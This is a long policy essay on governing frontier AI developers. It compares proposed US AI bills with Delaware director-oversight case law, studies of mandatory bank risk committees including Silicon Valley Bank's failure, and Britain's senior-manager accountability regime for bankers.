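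Anthropic's draft would require testing, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. As Khan described it, the proposal Anthropic published in June would have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Neither account mentions a duty to have anything like Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust. That absence is surprising if Anthropic regards the Trust as important to safety, though a company may have good reasons not to propose its own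 unusual structure for everyone.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model, as in OpenAI's plan.

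ARI's blueprint would constrain a company's decisions most directly. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or release of a model. If people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would stop until they settled the dispute. The regulator would periodically raise the minimum standards and could never reduce the margin of safety, so a founder could not weaken the company's framework below those standards just before a launch. Federal examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks would check compliance.

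The blueprint would also make each developer name an officer responsible for its framework, but the officer would presumably be an employee whom the chief executive could dismiss. Some of the bills that Crowell & Moring list would go further and impose criminal penalties on individuals. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans one that would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. A bill from Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to shut their systems down after certain catastrophes. It would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to do so, but that requirement doesn't specify who inside the company may shut a system down.

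The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially, so ARI's further criticism that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation is slightly too strong. But the bill doesn't protect staff who report incidents from dismissal, a large omission in a system whose auditors and verifiers depend on staff speaking frankly. On paper, the voluntary White House accord goes further on structure than any of these federal proposals, because it calls for an independent board committee.

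### The duty Delaware already imposes on directors

Delaware's older case law does require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. The duty dates from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors for referring patients, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try to make sure the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea and wrote that directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it.

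*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A stockholder obtained the board's records and found no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about bad test results. The company's lawyers argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that its managers had safety procedures. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" at a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself had made no effort to monitor it. Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

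The risk of catastrophic misuse is probably as central to Anthropic or OpenAI as listeria was to Blue Bell, so a board that never discussed dangerous capabilities could face a similar suit. The cases don't require a committee, but a committee that meets and keeps minutes is the easiest way to show good faith. Delaware law therefore already gives directors a reason to create part of what a governance mandate would require.

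The duty is hard to enforce, partly because of limits on who can sue. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf only by showing, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. People injured by a model, employees and regulators have no such claim. Any money recovered goes to the company, and damages are based on the company's losses. If a disaster cost the public $50 billion and the developer $1 billion, the directors' liability would be based on the $1 billion.

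The stockholder must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Poor judgement and ordinary negligence are not enough. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Judges dismiss most such cases early, and the stronger ones tend to settle. When stockholders took Zuckerberg and other Meta directors to trial in July 2025 over the company's privacy violations, the parties settled on the second day.

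Above all, it is a duty to monitor, so a board can monitor a danger carefully and then accept it. If the founder's directors read the worrying test result, discussed it for an afternoon and let the release go ahead, a court would normally treat this as a business decision and leave it alone. But Delaware directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, however profitable that would be.

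The AI statutes may therefore matter more than their fines suggest. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. Directors who knew of a violation and did nothing might face a claim in Delaware for all the harm it caused the company. California's $1 million fine would be trivial by comparison. No court has yet decided such a case about AI. This potential liability also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks that are difficult to violate, unless a regulator sets minimum requirements for them.

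OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their stockholders can also sue directors for failing to balance the public purpose against profit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Many of Anthropic's investors could meet that test.

SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's cases do not govern it. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that stockholders must own before they sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of stock.

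## Did mandatory risk committees make banks safer?

Delaware law lets directors choose how to monitor their company's main danger, but in 2010 Congress required large American banks to have a board risk committee. Some banks already had one and others had to create one, so researchers could compare the two groups. They have not found that the compulsory committees reduced risk.

### Why legislators blamed bank boards

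The investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 spread panic through the financial system, had raised its firm-wide risk limit several times while its losses on mortgage securities grew. *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (Wishnick, 2026) recounts from the bankruptcy examiner's report that Lehman's directors accepted the increases they knew about and failed to find out about other risks. Senators of both parties blamed boards. Jack Reed, a Democrat, said broken "governance structures" had left banks unable to monitor risk, and Jim Bunning, a Republican, wanted to hold directors accountable so that they would take more care.

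But careful directors may also accept too much risk. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $1 billion, and its managers can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $3 billion or losing $5 billion. On average, the bet loses $1 billion. But the shareholders can lose only their $1 billion, so on average they gain $1 billion. If the bet fails, the other $4 billion of losses falls on depositors, the deposit insurance fund or taxpayers. A director who faithfully serves the shareholders should take this bet. The temptation grows as a bank gets closer to failure, because its shareholders have less left to lose. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection".

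Congress considered two versions of the risk committee requirement. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell wanted committees at public companies in every industry, to protect shareholders. Senator Christopher Dodd wanted them only at large financial firms, alongside other limits on risk, to protect the financial system. Wishnick shows that the final law mostly followed Dodd's version, so its purpose was to restrain risks that shareholders might be happy to take.

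### What the rules require

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to write the detailed rules. The Fed supervises bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. Its rules, known as Regulation YY, followed in 2014. The main requirements, most of which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), are:

- The committee has an independent chair and at least one member with experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.
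- At the larger banks, risk is the committee's only job, and it reports directly to the full board.
- It approves the bank's risk-management policies, meets at least once a quarter and keeps records of its decisions.
- A chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and limiting risk, reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

The committee requirement first applied to listed holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, and the chief risk officer requirement applied to those with at least $50 billion. In 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) then sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories, with the strictest standards for the largest global banks. The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive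 of 2013 also requires significant banks to have a risk committee of non-executive board members.

These committees oversee how a bank manages risk. They approve policies and limits, but they don't vote on each loan or trade.

### Banks that chose strong risk management

The most encouraging evidence comes from before the mandate. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, smaller extreme losses on their shares, and better returns during it.

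Strong risk managers may have prevented losses, or cautious boards may have both hired powerful risk managers and avoided dangerous mortgages. In the second case, forcing a reckless bank to adopt the same management structure would achieve little.

Having a risk committee seems to have mattered less than having a chief risk officer who reported to the board. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz and colleagues, 2026) looked at 61 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 of which had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, the banks with committees did no better on share volatility, extreme losses, bad loans or shareholder returns, after allowing for differences such as size and complexity. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the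 board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Both studies compared banks that had chosen their own arrangements.

### Banks that the law forced to adopt a committee

The mandate made a better test possible, because some banks adopted a committee only when they had to. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, used data on American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2018. They first used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in risk at banks that lacked a committee or chief risk officer when the law passed with the change over the same period at banks that already complied. If risk fell equally in both groups, something other than the new committees was probably responsible. They left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance.

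Another test compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, using only those with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. A bank with $9 billion in assets is much like one with $11 billion, except that the law required the larger one to have a committee. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to repeat this test for chief risk officers.

The researchers measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's daily share returns. They also looked at extreme share losses, the estimated likelihood of default, the use of derivatives and the volume of bad loans. They ran 120 versions of the analysis and summarised them in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

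| Estimated effect of the required committee or officer | Share of the 120 versions |
|---|---|
| Significantly lower risk | 3% |
| Significantly higher risk | 14% |
| No statistically significant effect | 83% |

Chance could easily produce a 3% share of favourable results. The 14% share of unfavourable results is harder to attribute to chance, but the versions overlap heavily, so they do not count as separate experiments. The study concluded that the mandate had no significant effect in either direction.

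Risk did fall after 2010. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported strong evidence of a reduction after the law passed. But risk also fell at banks that didn't have to add a committee. Dodd-Frank also brought stress tests and other limits, and the crisis was ending. Anyone who compared only the newly compliant banks before and after 2010 might have credited the committees with the improvement.

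The study could have missed a real effect for three reasons. The comparison banks already had committees, but Regulation YY probably strengthened some of those too, which would hide part of the benefit. The test around the $10 billion threshold covers regional lenders, so it is weak evidence about a bank the size of JPMorgan, which is more like a frontier developer. Most importantly, a committee that prevents one collapse in thirty years could be well worth having, but a study of eight fairly calm years would be unlikely to detect that benefit. The study is better evidence against a large, general reduction in risk than against a small reduction in the chance of disaster.

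Stulz and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Using data from 2003 to 2018, they treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as forced, and compared each bank before and after it created its committee. The forced committees did not reduce risk. The voluntary ones reduced extreme losses but increased everyday volatility.

The researchers counted a committee member as an expert if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a master's degree in business or finance. Among banks that set up risk committees voluntarily, going from no experts to half experts was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, compared with a 2006 average of about 0.5%. Among banks that the law forced to set up committees, expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher returns. A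 rule requiring experts might therefore not reproduce the results seen at the voluntary committees, though counting anyone with an MBA as an expert is a loose test.

### Why a required committee might change little

Interviews that Stulz and colleagues conducted in 2017 with the risk committee chairs of 14 banks are evidence against the explanation that the forced committees were for show. The chairs described speaking directly to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, and most met regulators. None of them, including those whose committees existed because of the law, said the board would hand the work back to the audit committee if the mandate ended. However, the chairs had agreed to talk about their own work. When asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

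The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up an average of 54% of meeting time. Some of this work may be useful, since preparing for a stress test means thinking about what could go wrong. But time spent on compliance leaves less time to discuss dangers that the rules don't cover.

A second explanation is that the committees worked as their boards wanted. Directors who trust their risk reports may let a bank take more risk if they think shareholders will be well paid for it. The law was supposed to change this, but Wishnick argues that the Fed never told the committees to put the bank's safety ahead of shareholders. Regulation YY mostly prescribes process, except on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts on time. Ten of the 16 largest banks had committee charters that did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. All 16 paid their risk committee members in the same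 mix of cash and shares as their other directors.

Enforcement followed the same pattern. Wishnick found three institutions that the Fed had penalised over board oversight of financial risk, and the Fed's orders against them dealt mostly with process. The committees' independence rules came largely from the stock exchanges, which designed them to separate directors from managers, so directors can satisfy the rules and still want the bank to take the risks that shareholders want.

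### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had a risk committee when it failed in March 2023. Its deposits had grown quickly during the technology boom, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low interest. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to take their money elsewhere. Most deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, so customers had good reason to pull their money out fast once they doubted the bank. Regulators closed it on 10 March, the day after customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion.

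The committee had plenty of warning. It met far more often in its last year than such committees usually do, and its members included a former partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young and a former under-secretary of the Treasury. In April 2022 the bank breached its own limit on interest-rate risk, which it tested by simulating a sharp rise in rates. The bank then changed the assumptions behind the calculation. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reports that it had hired a consultant, who judged its deposits to be safer than previously thought. Deposits that stay longer at low interest are worth more to a bank when rates rise, so assuming that they would stay longer offset the simulated losses on the bonds and removed the breach, although the bank still owned the same bonds.

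The committee also approved managers' decisions to close out hedges, contracts that would have paid the bank as rates rose. Closing them produced an immediate profit, which helped the bank meet analysts' forecasts. About three months before the collapse, the committee allowed the bank to pay $294 million to its parent company to support payouts to shareholders. Wishnick interprets these decisions as a gamble for resurrection. They may instead have been ordinary misjudgement, since the managers were worried that rates would fall again and the hedges would lose money. Either way, the committee heard the warnings and let the managers continue.

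The chief risk officer left around April 2022, and the bank took most of a year to replace her. Regulation YY required the holder of this post to report emerging risks to the committee. The post had been weak even when filled. Federal Reserve supervisors, quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, found that the risk committee relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer's performance. They also wrote that the board's committees had not "sufficiently challenged management on the content of the risk information" they received. An officer whose appraisal depends on the chief executive has a reason to soften bad news about him, whatever the formal reporting line.

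The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed both its own staff and Silicon Valley Bank for the bank's failure. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" and wrote that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Supervisors had found weak oversight of liquidity at the bank in November 2021, sixteen months before the run. By the end, the bank had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action and had not delivered it when the bank failed.

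Earlier examiners had rated the directors' oversight satisfactory while the bank was growing towards $100 billion in assets, although the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes concerns serious enough to justify considering a lower rating for management. Barr's review also blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and less assertive supervision. Silicon Valley Bank was large enough to need a risk committee under both the old rule and the new one, so the change in the committee threshold was not itself the problem. However, the bank stayed exempt for longer from the tougher standards for larger banks.

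Rescuing the depositors cost the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. The Fed took no enforcement action against the bank's directors, but the fund's managers later sued some of them, which is relevant to whether personal liability would make directors more careful. A single failure can't show how often committees succeed, and nobody publishes a review when a committee talks a chief executive out of a bad decision.

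### What carries over to AI developers

The bank mandate solved the problem of competition, because a bank with a risk committee no longer had to worry that a large rival would save money by going without one. Only 20% of large banks had a committee in 2003, and more than 90% have had one since 2014. But the mandate completed a change that was already under way. Voluntary adoption had taken the share above 45% by 2007, and by 2018 more than half of banks with less than $10 billion in assets had a committee that the law didn't require. Within eight years Congress had exempted banks between $10 billion and $50 billion, so a legal requirement can erode too, through lobbying and fading memories of the crisis.

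The most useful lessons for AI are about how to draft the law. If a law required a committee without stating its purpose, the directors on it would probably weigh catastrophic risk as shareholders do. A developer's shareholders, like the bank's in the $5 billion bet, can lose no more than their investment. For banks, Wishnick proposes a committee charter that explicitly puts safety first when it conflicts with shareholders' interests, and a duty on committee members to report serious concerns to supervisors. Both are missing from the White House accord, but could be written into an AI statute.

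A committee also needs someone who will tell it the truth, which at an AI developer would usually be the head of safety. A law could have the committee, instead of the chief executive, appoint and dismiss that person and set their pay, and could prohibit major releases while the post is vacant. Outside supervision can also be too slow, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank, where the Fed's examiners had legal access to the bank's records and years of experience. The FRONTIER Act addresses this delay by giving verifiers only days to report, but that does not ensure that officials act on the reports.

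AI developers' risks are harder to measure than banks' risks. Banks have decades of data on defaults and interest rates, and since the 1990s supervisors had been urging them to control the risk that sank Silicon Valley Bank. That bank's committee had a numerical limit and knew when the bank had exceeded it. AI developers have no comparable history of losses, and Anthropic found its own capability levels more ambiguous than it had expected. Bankers could make a breach disappear by changing one assumption about deposits, and a developer could do so more easily by changing how it tests a model. Researchers would also struggle to judge whether an AI committee had worked, because AI has no equivalent of bad loans to count.

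AI committees could oversee risk more directly than bank committees can. A large bank makes thousands of risky decisions a day, so its directors can only supervise the system that makes them. A frontier developer releases a few major models a year, so a committee could examine and vote on each one. None of the bank studies tested a committee with that power, so their results apply better to the committee in the White House accord, which reviews reports, than to one that can refuse a release.

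## Did personal accountability change how senior bankers behave?

Britain responded to the financial crisis partly by making named bank executives personally answerable to a regulator for specific parts of the business. These executives can't blame a committee for decisions in their own areas. Most British bankers say the system has improved behaviour, but there is little independent evidence, regulators have penalised few executives, and the government is now cutting the system back to help London compete.

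### Where the regime came from

HBOS, a large British lender, came close to collapse in 2008. The regulator later fined Peter Cummings, the head of the bank's corporate lending division, but nobody above him. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after a scandal over traders' manipulation of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, 2013). In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The first of the report's five themes was making individual responsibility a reality, especially at the top.

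Parliament legislated the same year, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began at banks in March 2016. It later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

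### Approval, responsibilities and reasonable steps

The regime covers the people in a bank's most senior posts, including the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, the chair, and the directors who chair the audit and risk committees. The bank first assesses its candidate's fitness, based on honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. It must also get references covering the previous six years. It then applies to the regulator, and the candidate can't start until the regulator approves.

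In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one, because a firm can withdraw before the decision. Firms probably withdrew some of the 98 because they expected a rejection, but the figures don't show how many.

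Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties they answer for. The bank keeps a map showing how these statements fit together, and it must assign certain duties to somebody, such as responsibility for its whistleblowing arrangements. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for and keep it within the rules. They may delegate tasks, but they must also take reasonable steps in delegating them.

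Below this level, banks must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. The regulators don't approve these people. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity, apply to almost everyone.

### The reversed burden of proof

The 2013 law contained a harsher rule that never took effect. If a bank broke a regulatory requirement, the senior manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* pointed out that, because of this defence, the rule did not impose strict liability.

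The law firm CMS objected in its *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) that banks take key decisions collectively, that making individuals prove their innocence was unfair, and that competent people would refuse the jobs. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury dropped the reversed burden of proof in the bill that extended the regime to the whole financial sector. Lord Garel-Jones, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that the change restored natural fairness, a fundamental principle of British law (Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015)).

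CMS's *Senior managers and certification regime extension to all FS sectors* (2015) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, Simon Morris, who called the decision to drop the "guilty until proven innocent" rule the most astonishing regulatory U-turn in decades. He thought the rule would never have made much difference in practice but had made Britain look hostile to finance. The Bank of England also played down the change, according to City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers*. If both were right, Parliament gave up a mostly symbolic rule because its symbolism was driving people away.

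### A failed payments system

Suppose a bank replaces its payments system over a weekend, and on Monday a million customers can't pay their bills. The regulator concludes that the bank broke its rules on managing operational risk. To penalise an individual as well, it has to establish three things.

1. **Who was responsible.** The bank's map and her own statement show that the chief operating officer was in charge of technology while the bank planned the change. If she had taken the job a month earlier, the regulator could judge her only on that month.
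2. **What she did.** Emails and minutes show that two of the five trial runs failed. She asked the supplier whether it had fixed the fault, received a one-line assurance and approved the launch.
3. **What would have been reasonable.** The test is objective. As Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?* explains, it asks what steps a reasonable person in that position could have been expected to take. The regulator might show that operations chiefs at similar banks would have insisted on a clean trial run, or kept the old system ready.

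The third step is the hardest because the regulator has to identify the steps she should have taken and prove that she didn't take them, as Skadden's *The UK Softens Its Approach to Senior Banker Regulatory Liability* (2015) describes. If she had insisted on a clean trial and got one, and the system then failed because of a fault that no trial could have found, she would have done her duty.

Now suppose she says that she phoned the supplier to demand another trial, but the supplier doesn't remember the call and no record survives. The regulator loses this point because it can't prove that she failed to ask. Under the reversed burden, she would have lost it because she couldn't prove that she did. The reversal mattered most where records were poor, and it would have given managers an even stronger reason to write everything down.

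### What the PRA found in 2020

The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and about 120 replied. It also surveyed senior managers and its own supervisors, and interviewed practitioners and advisers. Among senior managers, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 96% of firms agreed. Around 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms in the PRA's remit, but the sample is large enough for a rough estimate. The bigger problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy worked. It acknowledged this and advised caution.

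A better measure comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body that asks bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to make the regime look good, but the survey's membership widened over this period, and memories of the crisis and of large fines might have produced some of the rise even without the regime.

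The records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, but the PRA couldn't find that the regime had increased such cuts. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA only 16 times of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, a number the PRA called modest. There were about 7,850 senior posts at the time.

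Few studies isolate the regime's effect on risk, partly because it began at every British bank on the same day. Researchers therefore lack a comparison group like the one in the American studies of risk committees.

Older evidence suggests that bankers take less risk when their own wealth is exposed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected newly married women's property from their husbands' creditors. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But those bankers stood to lose family wealth as soon as their bank failed, whereas a British senior manager loses money only if a regulator proves a case.

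In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments and found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they must explain to a well-informed audience, whose views they can't guess, how they decided. People who must answer only for results, or who learn afterwards that they must answer for a decision, tend to defend what they have already done. The reasonable-steps duty mostly concerns how a manager decided, so it is closer to the kind of accountability that encourages careful thought.

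### Staley and Abarca

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. The following year the bank received anonymous letters criticising someone it had hired, and Staley had its security staff try to identify the author, though the letters should have been protected as whistleblowing. In 2018 the two regulators fined him about £642,000 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job.

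In 2019 Barclays told the FCA in a letter that its chief executive, Jes Staley, did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the wording, but emails between the two men showed that they were close. He resigned in November 2021 over the investigation, and in 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

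In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The main supplier belonged to TSB's parent company. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB tested them properly. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

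Abarca's case closely resembles the payments example and shows that the duty can be enforced against someone who was merely careless. Staley lost his career in banking over his own conduct towards a whistleblower and a regulator. Neither case held a chief executive accountable for taking too much business risk, the failing that most worried politicians after 2008.

### Weighing the objections

Enforcement has been sparse. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 report, and it concluded the Abarca case only in 2023. Ocorian, a compliance consultancy, reports that the perceived lack of enforcement has led some people to question whether the regime is tough enough. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. In its letters to banks, it increasingly asks which senior manager will fix a given problem, and its then head, Sam Woods,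 said that it would ask who was "on the hook". The PRA's account is plausible, because a manager who knows she is named as responsible has a reason to act before anything fails. But penalties would also be rare if managers had learned that the regulators rarely win.

The complaint about defensive paperwork has more evidence behind it. *SMCR*, by the trade body UK Finance, reports that some managers in its survey with the law firm Ashurst thought the regime had made people concentrate on recording decisions. However, much of the paperwork comes from yearly certificates and from updating documents whenever someone goes on leave, and a government could drop those requirements without changing the duty to take reasonable steps. Some records are also useful, because an executive who has to write down why she is accepting a failed test may decide not to accept it.

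Blame could also move downwards. In the TSB case, the PRA fined the technology chief, although the whole board had an interest in launching on time. The regime limits this by requiring the chief executive to have a statement of responsibilities too, and by holding managers to account for how they delegate. Most firms also told the PRA that individual duties complement the board's collective responsibility. The evidence doesn't show whether a regulator would pursue a chief executive who had pressed a subordinate to hurry without leaving a record.

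Before the regime began, a City head-hunter said the reversed burden of proof would "undoubtedly" put people off joining boards (City AM's *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears*). In 2020 most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed, though some had trouble finding candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in general demand. The PRA had no data that could settle the matter. Complaints about recruitment nevertheless became one of the arguments for reform.

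### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the regime had played a key role in raising standards but acknowledged its costs and frictions. In July 2025 the government and both regulators consulted on changes that aimed to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises the 58 responses. Firms said the yearly certificate had become a formality, and several reported that the personal accountability rules deterred candidates, particularly Americans. A minority warned that banks might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from parent companies.

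The regulators were already deciding applications quickly when they made a first set of modest changes in April 2026. According to the FCA (2026), the PRA had decided all of its most recent batch within the three-month legal limit and 98% within two months. The law firm Simmons & Simmons dismissed the April changes as tweaks, and its *SMCR+ View* (2026) described "a real opportunity for strong advocacy" for larger ones.

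On 22 October, the regulators proposed larger changes, including abolishing certification, which covers about 139,000 people. Banks would also no longer need prior approval for several senior posts, including the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Instead, they would do the checks themselves and notify the regulator. Chief executives, finance chiefs, chief risk officers and board chairs would still need approval. Operations chiefs would too, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents.

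These changes are still proposals. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the regulators hope to apply the new rules in the second half of that year. The changes depend on a bill that had passed the House of Lords and reached the Commons by late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA estimates the regime costs the firms it covers £434.5 million a year. The FCA expects the changes to cut this by about 53%, or £230 million, with £133 million of the saving coming from the end of certification. The PRA's new head, Katharine Braddick, called growth "the key economic policy question of this moment", according to Norman's *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To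 Bad Apples* warned about the move to notification. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026), a law-firm summary, says the regulators are willing to lighten the burden even where they recognise that risk may rise.

Even when a law protects checks from competition between companies, competition between countries can still put pressure on them. The regime binds every British bank, but London competes with New York, which has nothing as broad. Frontier AI developers would make the same argument about China or any other country with lighter rules.

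The erosion has limits, though. The duty to take reasonable steps has survived ten years and would apply even to the posts that no longer needed approval. Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore also adopted similar regimes, so competition between countries has not pushed only towards weaker rules. Some of the cuts may only remove paperwork that protects nobody, such as certificates that go unread. That is harder to argue for the posts moving to notification, because heads of internal audit and chairs of risk committees are supposed to check the chief executive.

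### Accountable executives at AI developers

Proposals for AI developers borrow parts of this system. California's SB 1047 and ARI's blueprint both put named staff in charge of safety rules. In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill first introduced in 2023, would have required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an AI officer. Jonas Schuett and colleagues included a chief risk officer among the practices they put to experts in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). None of these combines the three features that give the British banking regime its force: a regulator's approval of the person, a written list of that person's responsibilities, and a personal penalty for failing to take reasonable steps.

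Britain has already extended a narrow version of personal accountability to technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator can require an internet company to name a senior manager, who may be criminally liable if the company fails to answer the regulator's demands for information and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent this.

The third step of the payments example is the difficult one for AI. Operations chiefs at banks have replaced many computer systems, so a regulator can find out what a careful chief does. Few people have run safety at a frontier developer, and they disagree about which tests are worth running. But many of the duties an executive might have do not depend on settling that disagreement.

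| Duty | What the regulator would have to prove | Nearest banking case |
|---|---|---|
| Be truthful with the regulator and outside evaluators | The executive approved a misleading statement | Staley's letter about Epstein |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | The executive tried to identify or punish one | Staley's search for the letter-writer |
| Check assurances from suppliers and auditors | The executive accepted one without testing it | Abarca at TSB |
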